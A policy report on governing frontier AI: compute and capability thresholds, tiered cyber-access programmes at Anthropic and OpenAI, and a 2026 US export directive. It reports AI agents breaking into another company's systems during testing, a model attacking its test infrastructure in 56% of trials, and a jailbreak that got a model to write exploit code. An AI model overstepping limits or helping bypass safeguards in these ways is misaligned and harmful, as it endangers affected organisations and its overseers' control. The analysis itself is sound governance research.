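# Policy options for restricting access to advanced AI systems and testing them before release

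## How advanced AI models are built and released, and where rules can apply

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software or summarise a scientific paper and, when a company connects it to the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a handful of companies can afford to build one. Governments, researchers and the companies have proposed limiting the harm such models might do by keeping some material out of the training data, testing the model before release, restricting who may use it, restricting what it may do, or taking it off the market. Each measure applies at a different point in a model's life, and much of the disagreement about them is over which point matters.

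Some of the proposals go back to 2023, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, advocated licences for powerful models. Governments then largely lost interest. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, the White House began to worry again after April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. A summary from the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes models that find unknown flaws and write working exploits with minimal human input. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Democrats then won back Congress in the midterm elections, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their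 sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that they intend to legislate. In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast.

### From data to release

Developers begin by collecting an immense number of examples from the internet, then remove duplicates and unwanted material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, notes that they can also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. A rule about what a model may learn would first apply at this stage.

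The next stage is pre-training. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, a number called a weight. Software runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips at a single site in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. The finished model is a file of weights. Anyone who obtains a copy can run and alter it, so nearly every law and code on the subject includes some duty to guard the weights against theft.

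The need for so many chips gives governments something physical to regulate. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) list the actors that a rule could target, from chip makers and cloud providers, through data suppliers and model developers, to application companies and users. They argue that the further upstream a rule applies, the blunter it is. A limit on chips, for instance, restricts models for drug discovery as well as models for hacking. Such a limit may also be getting easier to evade, since developers have learned to spread training over several data centres.

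Pre-training produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but has not yet been taught how to behave. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs the developer wants and penalises those it does not. The model learns to refuse certain requests at this stage. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so there is no obvious point at which the model is finished and ready for a pre-release test. Legislators who want to require such a test have to specify which version the developer must submit.

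A model also needs software around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Developers also add "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on a computer. A model with scaffolding is called an agent. Limits on what a system may do belong at this level, because the same weights are far less dangerous without an internet connection or permission to run code. Many safeguards also belong at this level. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. OpenAI describes several layers of safeguards in *Path to Astra* (2026): training the model to refuse, separate classifiers that detect abuse, and finding abuse after the fact and acting against the offenders.

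The first users are usually the company's own staff. The law treats this stage, called internal deployment, differently from release. Under California's frontier AI act, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to a third party. Deployment triggers a public report about the model. For internal use, a large developer need only have published a general account of how it manages the risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. But a model that acts on its own could cause harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI seems to have reached the same conclusion. After the break-in, it paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Its *Safety overview GPT-6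 Astra* lists stricter isolation, encryption of the saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything the model does, and an evaluation that can block internal use. No statute required the company to take any of these steps in that form.

After giving its own staff access to a model, a developer may extend access to selected partners, such as government testers, security firms or a few large customers. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), asks officials to design a voluntary scheme for this stage. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and choose those partners together with the government. Restrictions on who may use a model can end with this stage or continue after general release as tiered access, in which different users get different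 capabilities.

How a developer releases a model to the public determines which rules can still work afterwards. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The provider can monitor for misuse, tighten filters quickly, close accounts or withdraw the model. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights. This greatly benefits researchers and smaller firms, but users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model unmonitored. The developer also cannot recall the weights once they are released, so withdrawal is a remedy only for hosted models.

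Hosting a model does not fully protect its abilities either, because someone with ordinary access can copy some of them without seeing the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have obtained highly capable students from as few as 1,000 examples.

Legislators have also found withdrawal politically difficult. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such "kill switch" requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York, but AP reports that by December 2026 some members of Congress again wanted one.

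After releasing a hosted model, providers keep adjusting it for as long as they offer it, and earlier test results may no longer hold after each adjustment. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version, but large developers write their own criteria for what counts as substantial.

### Which models count as "frontier"

A rule covering every AI model would burden thousands of harmless ones, so drafters need a way to pick out the few that matter. They have used three measures: the amount of computation used in training, the money involved, and the results of capability tests. The table shows how five texts combine them.

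| Text | Status | What brings a model or its developer within it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest tier for general-purpose models | Enacted 2024 | More than 10^25 training operations (a presumption), or high-impact capabilities in tests, or a decision of the European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Enacted 2025 | More than 10^26 training operations; heavier duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
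| New York RAISE Act | Signed 2025 | In its final version, the same compute and revenue figures as California |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Bill | More than $5 million of computing for the model, and more than $100 million for all the developer's models over twelve months |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Issued 2026, voluntary | Result on a classified test of hacking ability; the director of the National Security Agency decides |

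An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication. The figure of 10^25, or ten million billion billion, is the total for all of training, though many people misread the usual abbreviation, FLOPs, as a speed. The American figure is ten times higher.

Legislators favor compute thresholds mainly because a developer can work out its compute in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the recitals of the EU act, which say that a provider should know before training ends that it will exceed the threshold. California's legislature similarly instructed the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell beforehand that the law will cover it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

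On that last point, compute does rather badly. In May 2026, CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI to count the models trained with the most compute. It found only three above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Claude Mythos Preview, which had alarmed the White House a month earlier, is not among the three. This is probably because outsiders lack the information to estimate its training compute, not because the model is small. If so, the count is a minimum.

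A deeper problem is that compute measures the effort put into a model, which is an unreliable guide to how dangerous the model is. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, warned that the EU threshold may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that since early 2025, more of the gains in capability have come from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but no training threshold can count the compute a model uses when it answers. A fixed threshold also covers more models as large training runs become common. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months and reported that the Commission had not committed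 to raising it.

The EU act makes some allowance for this. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, crossing the threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest by showing what its model can actually do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after weighing factors such as its number of parameters, its training data and the kinds of input it handles.

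Revenue thresholds are meant to spare small companies the paperwork, but revenue doesn't measure anything about the model. A new laboratory with rich investors and few customers could train an enormous model while its revenue stayed under $500 million. California would require it to issue a basic report on the model and report serious incidents promptly, but not to publish a safety framework. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so. SB 53 opens with a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

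Whether a rule covers DeepSeek-R1 depends on what the rule measures. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this model in January 2025, at a purported cost of only $6 million. A threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover it. Michigan's spending test appears to be written with R1 in mind, and would cover it if one counts the hundreds of experiments that preceded the final training run. New York's legislators included distilled models in a draft of the RAISE Act, then removed them. That was probably wise, because a statute that names a technique invites arguments in court over which models qualify, and even specialists describe R1 differently. CSIS calls it a distilled model, while the *International AI Safety Report* describes it as the teacher from which DeepSeek distilled others.

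A rule based on tested capability comes closest to targeting what people fear, and it would cover a cheap model as readily as an expensive one. But a model can be tested only once it exists, which is too late for any rule about training. Such a rule is also only as reliable as the test. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system proves in the world. The American order concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help to make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers. And because its benchmark is classified, a developer cannot determine for itself whether its model is covered. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, go furthest in relying on capability. They define frontier AI by capability with no fixed threshold, and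 let the boundary move with the tools and permissions that a model has. That is a sensible way to describe the field, but no company could use it to tell in advance whether it had to comply.

The European arrangement looks the soundest of these on paper, because it uses compute as an easy first filter but lets evidence about capability bring in models below the threshold or exempt models above it. How well it works will depend on whether the Commission is willing to use its powers to designate a small model or change the threshold.

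### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and who can get it to do things

A model's safety depends on its capability, its propensity, and who has access to it. Capability is what the model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. Propensity is what it tends to do when it could act in different ways. Access covers who can use the model and which of those people can get past its safeguards. Serious harm requires a model capable of causing it, and either a propensity in the model to cause it or a person with access who misuses the model.

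*Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI found its Astra model well ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in capability. Under expert direction, Astra assembled a series of exploits that broke out of a web browser's protected area and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI obtained its benchmark results with the wider access it plans for defensive security work, so they do not describe what an ordinary customer gets.

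Although Astra is the more capable model, it was less inclined than Sol to overstep, at least in OpenAI's test. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulated setting where they could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The result deserves some caution because OpenAI designed the test after its own agents had misbehaved in this way, and had made respect for such limits a particular aim of Astra's training. Avoiding a failure that the developer was trying to fix is weaker evidence about failures that the developer has not thought of.

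OpenAI tested Astra and Sol with known tricks for getting forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, while Sol refused 59%. Safeguards outside the model would have to stop the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse.

The distinction matters because each kind of rule addresses only some of these questions. Screening customers does not prevent a model from taking unauthorised actions during training, on its developer's own machines. Training a model to behave well does not protect against a thief who has the weights and can retrain it. Removing the dangerous capability would address both risks, but in the case of hacking it would also deprive defenders of a tool they want, because finding a flaw to repair it takes the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

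## Restricting who may use a model

If repairing a flaw takes the same skill as exploiting it, a developer can try to limit who uses that skill instead of removing it from the model. Tiered access sets these limits according to who users are and what they need. A penetration tester, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weak points, might get help writing an exploit, while someone with an ordinary account would be refused. Tiers work only when the developer hosts the model, because a user who has the weights can bypass the restrictions.

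### Structured access and differential access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, worked out the theory of restricting access when AI researchers were mostly arguing about which models and code to publish. He pointed out that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use, so a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Publishing only part of a model works badly. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they released it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was useless to anyone without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

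Shevlane calls the alternative structured access, and it needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. They can be built into the software or into the procedures around it. For example, a developer that does not want its model making medical diagnoses can vet users instead of removing medical texts from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model or building a copy. A quota on queries, for example, slows distillation.

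Shevlane's aim was to prevent misuse. "Differential access" adds a second aim, which is to give defenders a capability before attackers have it, or instead of them. Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry by Design*, proposed it in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and later wrote in Lawfare that they had coined the term. They describe three approaches:

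- *Promote Access*, for lower-risk capabilities: the developer opens them widely and encourages important defenders to adopt them.
- *Manage Access*, for medium risk: the developer controls distribution and gives some defenders priority.
- *Deny by Default*, for hacking ability on the level of a nation state: only selected defenders get it.

Defenders come first even under the last approach, so that they can prepare for the day when adversaries have something similar.

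IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* breaks the choice into five steps. The developer measures the model's hacking ability, including what others could add to it later, and sets a goal, such as early access for people who hunt for software flaws. It then ranks possible defenders by how securely they can use the model and how much everyone else depends on them, picks one of the three approaches, and puts the controls in place. The two ranking criteria can conflict, because people may depend heavily on a hospital or water utility that lacks the staff to keep a powerful hacking tool safe.

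*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes extending tiered access to every AI system, with public bodies running the tiers. Tier 1, AI for Learning, has deliberately limited models that anyone may download or use anonymously. Tier 2, AI for Exploration, serves researchers and businesses, who must register and identify themselves as capability rises. Tier 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI, is only for vetted organisations, and the provider logs what they do.

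To place a system, the public body would look at its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). Each points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest:

T = max{T_C(C), T_A(A), T_D(D), T_S(S)}

A moderately capable coding agent would therefore tend towards Tier 3 if it worked for long periods with delegated authority, and its developer could not lower the tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain also express the limit on access as X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), where X is the breadth of access, from 0 for no access to 1 for anonymous download. The limit B never rises as capability, autonomy or consequence rises. They give no values for B, so the formula expresses their principle but cannot be used to decide specific cases.

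The tier definitions matter more than the formula. Tier 3 includes models at or near the frontier, so on a plain reading ordinary subscribers would lose the best models they now use in ChatGPT or Claude. The companies' current schemes are much less restrictive, mostly withholding particular skills and leaving the rest of the model open to everyone.

### How a provider sorts its users

Anthropic and OpenAI both run such schemes for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set out the current three-tier version of its scheme in October 2026. OpenAI calls its scheme Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak.

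The provider first checks who is applying. Anthropic asks individuals for a passport or similar document and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI checks government ID and runs the kind of "know your customer" check that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 October, individuals in OpenAI's programme have also needed a physical security key, a small device whose secret code nobody can copy.

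Applicants next explain their purpose by describing their work. OpenAI makes an organisation's answers part of its contract, so a false answer can become a breach. Anthropic asks for more evidence from teams whose job is to attack systems. A testing firm can show, for instance, that it recently received public credit for discovering a flaw. A company's own team must prove that the company has a serious security programme, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and supply professional certificates, published work or a redacted report.

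To give approved users more than others get, the provider can relax the filters around an existing model or train a separate model that refuses less. OpenAI does both. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model complied with a set of advanced requests that OpenAI wrote, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% in the Blue tier, which removes the outside filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is trained to refuse less and available only in the Red tier, complied with 95.0%. Removing the filters hardly changed Sol's compliance, so its refusals of these requests evidently came from its own training. The Blue tier may still help a lot with milder work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting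 high refusal rates across all the frontier models.

| Tier | Who may apply | What approval adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a suspected flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | High-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids |
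| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on several general models, though not on GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra as well; GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber after a further approval |

The provider continues to monitor users after approving them. Anthropic stores the prompts and answers of nearly everyone in its programme to look for misuse, and the default storage period for Mythos models is 30 days. This is a drawback for security firms, whose prompts may describe a client's unfixed security flaws. Anthropic lets some organisations with an existing exemption avoid storage.

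Finally, the provider can take access away. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI can also suspend individuals who let their account security lapse, even if they have not misused the model.

### Who got the restricted models

Anthropic's initial access policy was much narrower than its present tiers. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), launched on 7 April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This was effectively Deny by Default, though Anthropic did not call it that. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The model's early finds included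 a flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including more suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of the partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By June, the first partners had found over 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical.

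That is a large number, but it comes from the company and its partners, and it counts only flaws found. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* likewise treats trusted access as useful only when defenders can also prioritise and repair flaws quickly. Some repair work did not need a restricted model. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that users of Claude Security, which then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. None of these figures measures how many attacks the head start prevented.

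The head start was also short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. By August, four months after Glasswing began, OpenAI had delayed Astra because of its hacking ability. If differential access is meant to gain time, its value depends on how many repairs were made in those months, which is the figure we know least about.

Anthropic next offered one model in two forms, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the current pair share the same underlying model. Fable is for general use and blocks or limits help in risky areas. Mythos is available to vetted security teams and life scientists. The first Fable passed risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that this happened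 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Most users seem to lose little from the split. On one benchmark of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to the safeguards. The few biologists whose work falls in the blocked area could lose much more than this average difference. The split also depends heavily on the safeguards, because anyone who defeats them in Fable gains the abilities of Mythos.

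A third arrangement gives people the restricted model's results but doesn't let them talk to it. Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Claude Security would use Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. This looks like the most promising of the three arrangements for defenders who could never pass strict vetting, although a detailed list of flaws is also useful to an attacker with someone else's code.

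OpenAI started with broader access. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes how OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who could prove more about themselves. OpenAI also gave an early specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the American and British government testing bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

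OpenAI has become stricter with its newest models. Ordinary users of GPT-6 Astra and verified defenders in the Blue tier both get the model with standard safeguards. Only organisations in the Red tier get fewer refusals, though OpenAI says it is working on extending this to the Blue tier. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and more than 400 in the core of a popular operating system. Google has fixed the V8 flaws. In August, OpenAI was still working with partners to repair the others.

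So the two companies have moved towards each other, with Anthropic letting more people in and OpenAI adding checks at the top.

### A screen with a million users

Screening users produces errors, and when attackers are rare, most of the errors affect honest people. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are malicious, and its screen catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented and probably overstate the screen's accuracy. The screen catches 99 of the 100 attackers, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest users. Of the 10,098 users it flags, about 1% are malicious.

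A provider that closed every flagged account would ban about 101 honest users for each attacker. A flag should therefore lead to a further check or a lower tier before a ban. Suppose reviewers look at all 10,098 cases, are as accurate as the screen, and make their mistakes independently of it. They would flag about 98 attackers and 100 honest users again, so roughly half the people flagged twice would be malicious. Real reviewers would do worse, because a penetration tester's requests look like an attacker's to both people and software.

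The provider can catch just as many attackers by screening fewer people. If only 10,000 of the million users want help with hacking, and all 100 attackers are among them, the same screen catches 99 attackers and flags 99 honest applicants. The other 990,000 users are not screened. This is a good reason to require verification only for access to the dangerous tier and not for ordinary work. Anthropic, for example, lets anyone review code and repair known flaws without verification.

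Either design still lets one attacker through. That may be tolerable if the tier offers malware analysis but intolerable if it offers working exploits, so the higher tiers need better screening, logging, and limits on use.

Appeals matter because so many of the people flagged are honest, but the current options are limited. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant apply again after seven days. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals from the Blue tier after finding a fault in its own verification process, apologised, and told them to reapply with no promise of success. A provider could let a human reviewer see the reasons for a rejection and reverse it, while keeping those reasons from the applicant, since an attacker who learns which check failed will know what to forge.

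### Disputes over who benefits and who decides

Small defenders have the most obvious reason to object to these restrictions. Most of the first Glasswing partners were among the world's richest technology companies, and the members added in June came from only a small share of the world's countries. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Both programmes require individuals to have a paid plan, and a small testing firm applying for Anthropic's Red Team tier may need at least two certified testers and a business registration a year old.

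Anthropic has responded partly with money and partly with products that deliver results without giving users the model. It has set up a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that secure open-source software, and has cut its list price for Mythos from $25 to $8 per million input tokens (the chunks of text by which it bills). A better answer is that when Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, everyone who runs the software benefits, including people in countries with no partner. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* partly concedes this point.

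That holds only for those who install the patch, and a clinic with old machines and no security staff may never do so. The people who proposed differential access made much the same complaint in Lawfare before Anthropic announced its fund. They wrote that neither company had a concrete plan for turning access into defence at the organisations that need it most. IAPS thinks government is better placed to do this, through grants, training and direct services.

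Another issue is who decides which organizations get access. Anthropic chose its partners and made its own estimates of how many people an attack on each might affect. Several partners sell security products, so access also gives them a commercial advantage. IAPS points out that companies choose without the classified intelligence that would show them who is under threat. Anthropic now reviews applications for its highest tier with the US government, which helps fill that gap but is less reassuring to a power company abroad, whose interests differ from the US government's. In June 2026, a US export-control order interrupted access to Mythos 5. A defender that a company turns away currently has nobody else to ask. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over projects like Glasswing, and Toh and Jain would make such bodies fully responsible for assigning tiers.

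This reflects a more general worry about concentrated power, which Shevlane anticipated. He doubted that giving everyone a technology spreads power evenly. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but the police keep the power to arrest people, and an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software on the boss. He also distinguished being free to use a tool from having a say in the rules for its use. Open release provides only the first. These are good arguments against assuming that openness is automatically democratic. They are much weaker arguments for leaving the decisions with a company, and Shevlane did not claim that they justified doing so. He compared developers to shops that sell alcohol, where the government decides whom they may not serve and the shop checks customers' ages. For access to frontier models, however, companies still write most of the rules they enforce. Toh and Jain admit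 that their scheme would concentrate capability among fewer users and that a broad middle tier would only partly reduce this.

Identities can also be borrowed, stolen or rented. An identity check establishes who opened an account, but not who is using it. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing members filled the Specialized tier's 25 places, about 5,000 people would have access, and an attacker would need only one of them to be careless or corrupt. Physical keys and company-controlled devices make theft harder, and Anthropic requires background checks for its two higher tiers. But a dishonest employee with a valid login can pass all of these checks, and the misuse could then be detected only from the logs, possibly after the damage was done. Both companies also forbid customers to pass their access on to outsiders without separate approval, because otherwise a single verified firm could resell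 the model to people the provider had never checked.

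## Restricting access by nationality, and restricting open weights

A government that wants to keep a model's abilities away from foreign adversaries can restrict who uses the model on its developer's servers. It can also stop the developer from publishing the weights or sending them abroad. In June 2026 the US government tried to restrict use by barring foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Within hours, no customers could use them, including Americans.

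### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable, the version for general use, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the Treasury Secretary, and that the order followed a 24-hour scramble.

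Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban covered the company's foreign employees. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull its newest model.

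Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A website can estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but not their citizenship. A passport would not be enough either, because American export rules generally exempt lawful permanent residents. A French engineer in Ohio would lose access on a work visa but keep it with a green card. Checking documents for Fable's hundreds of millions of users would have taken far longer than the order allowed. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect nationality data, which might let it comply with a similar order while cutting off fewer users.

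*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out two conflicting accounts of how serious Amazon's finding was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed that the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later tested eight other models and found that all of them could produce the exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

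These tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had a strong interest in this result, but the government has not published any contrary evidence. If Anthropic is right, the order denied attackers nothing that they couldn't get elsewhere. The best defence of the government comes from the export lawyer Loveless, who argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that cautious officials stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. That is a good reason for a pause of a few days, but a weaker one for a pause of nearly three weeks.

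Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos while Anthropic negotiated with the government over widening access.

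Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised to work with the government on future releases. OpenAI accepted restrictions without an export order. DW reports that the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and it launched the model that way on 26 June.

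One useful result was a proposal for grading "jailbreaks", the tricks that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and the current version scores each jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
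- how easily other people could find it.

If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first. A shared scale would at least have given the two sides something specific to argue about in June. But the companies drafting the scale sell AI models or the computing power to run them, so a government would be unwise to let them do the scoring alone.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged the directive in court. The Californian company makes software for lawyers, and its developers in Canada lost access immediately. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that it sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to set the directive aside. Legion dropped the case days after the government rescinded the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, so the suit ended without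 a ruling on whether the order was legal.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. For the order to be lawful, four things have to be true:

1. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on one company by private letter.
2. A trained model is something that the export rules cover.
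3. Letting a foreigner use the model counts as exporting it.
4. The provisions that Lutnick cited allow a ban on all foreigners.

Few people dispute that the Commerce Department can regulate by private letter. BIS regularly sends "is informed" letters, which tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of sale. But a letter covering all foreign nationals was new. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that BIS had used these letters mainly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, with specific buyers in mind.

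A model's weights also fit the export rules fairly well, since they are a file of technical information that someone could send abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might use an exemption for software that is already widely disseminated. This seems doubtful, because Anthropic had let people use Fable but kept its weights secret.

The hardest question is whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. The regulations define an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States. They also treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If Anthropic gives the weights to a Canadian employee in San Francisco, that is probably a deemed export. But a Canadian customer who types a question into Fable gets only an answer, and the weights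 stay on the server.

BIS's past guidance supports Anthropic's position here. In 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. It had also advised that renting out computing power is not an export, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use.

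The government has two plausible replies. The first is that access is a slow form of release, because a rival can ask the model enough questions to train a copy, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of this. *Harvard Law Review* compares distillation to reconstructing source code from the machine-readable version of a program. Engineers can do this with much labor, yet the rules expressly exclude the machine-readable version from deemed exports. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, since distillation can be much cheaper. Even so, the risk of distillation is a reason to limit how many questions a customer may ask, and does not obviously justify barring the customer from asking any.

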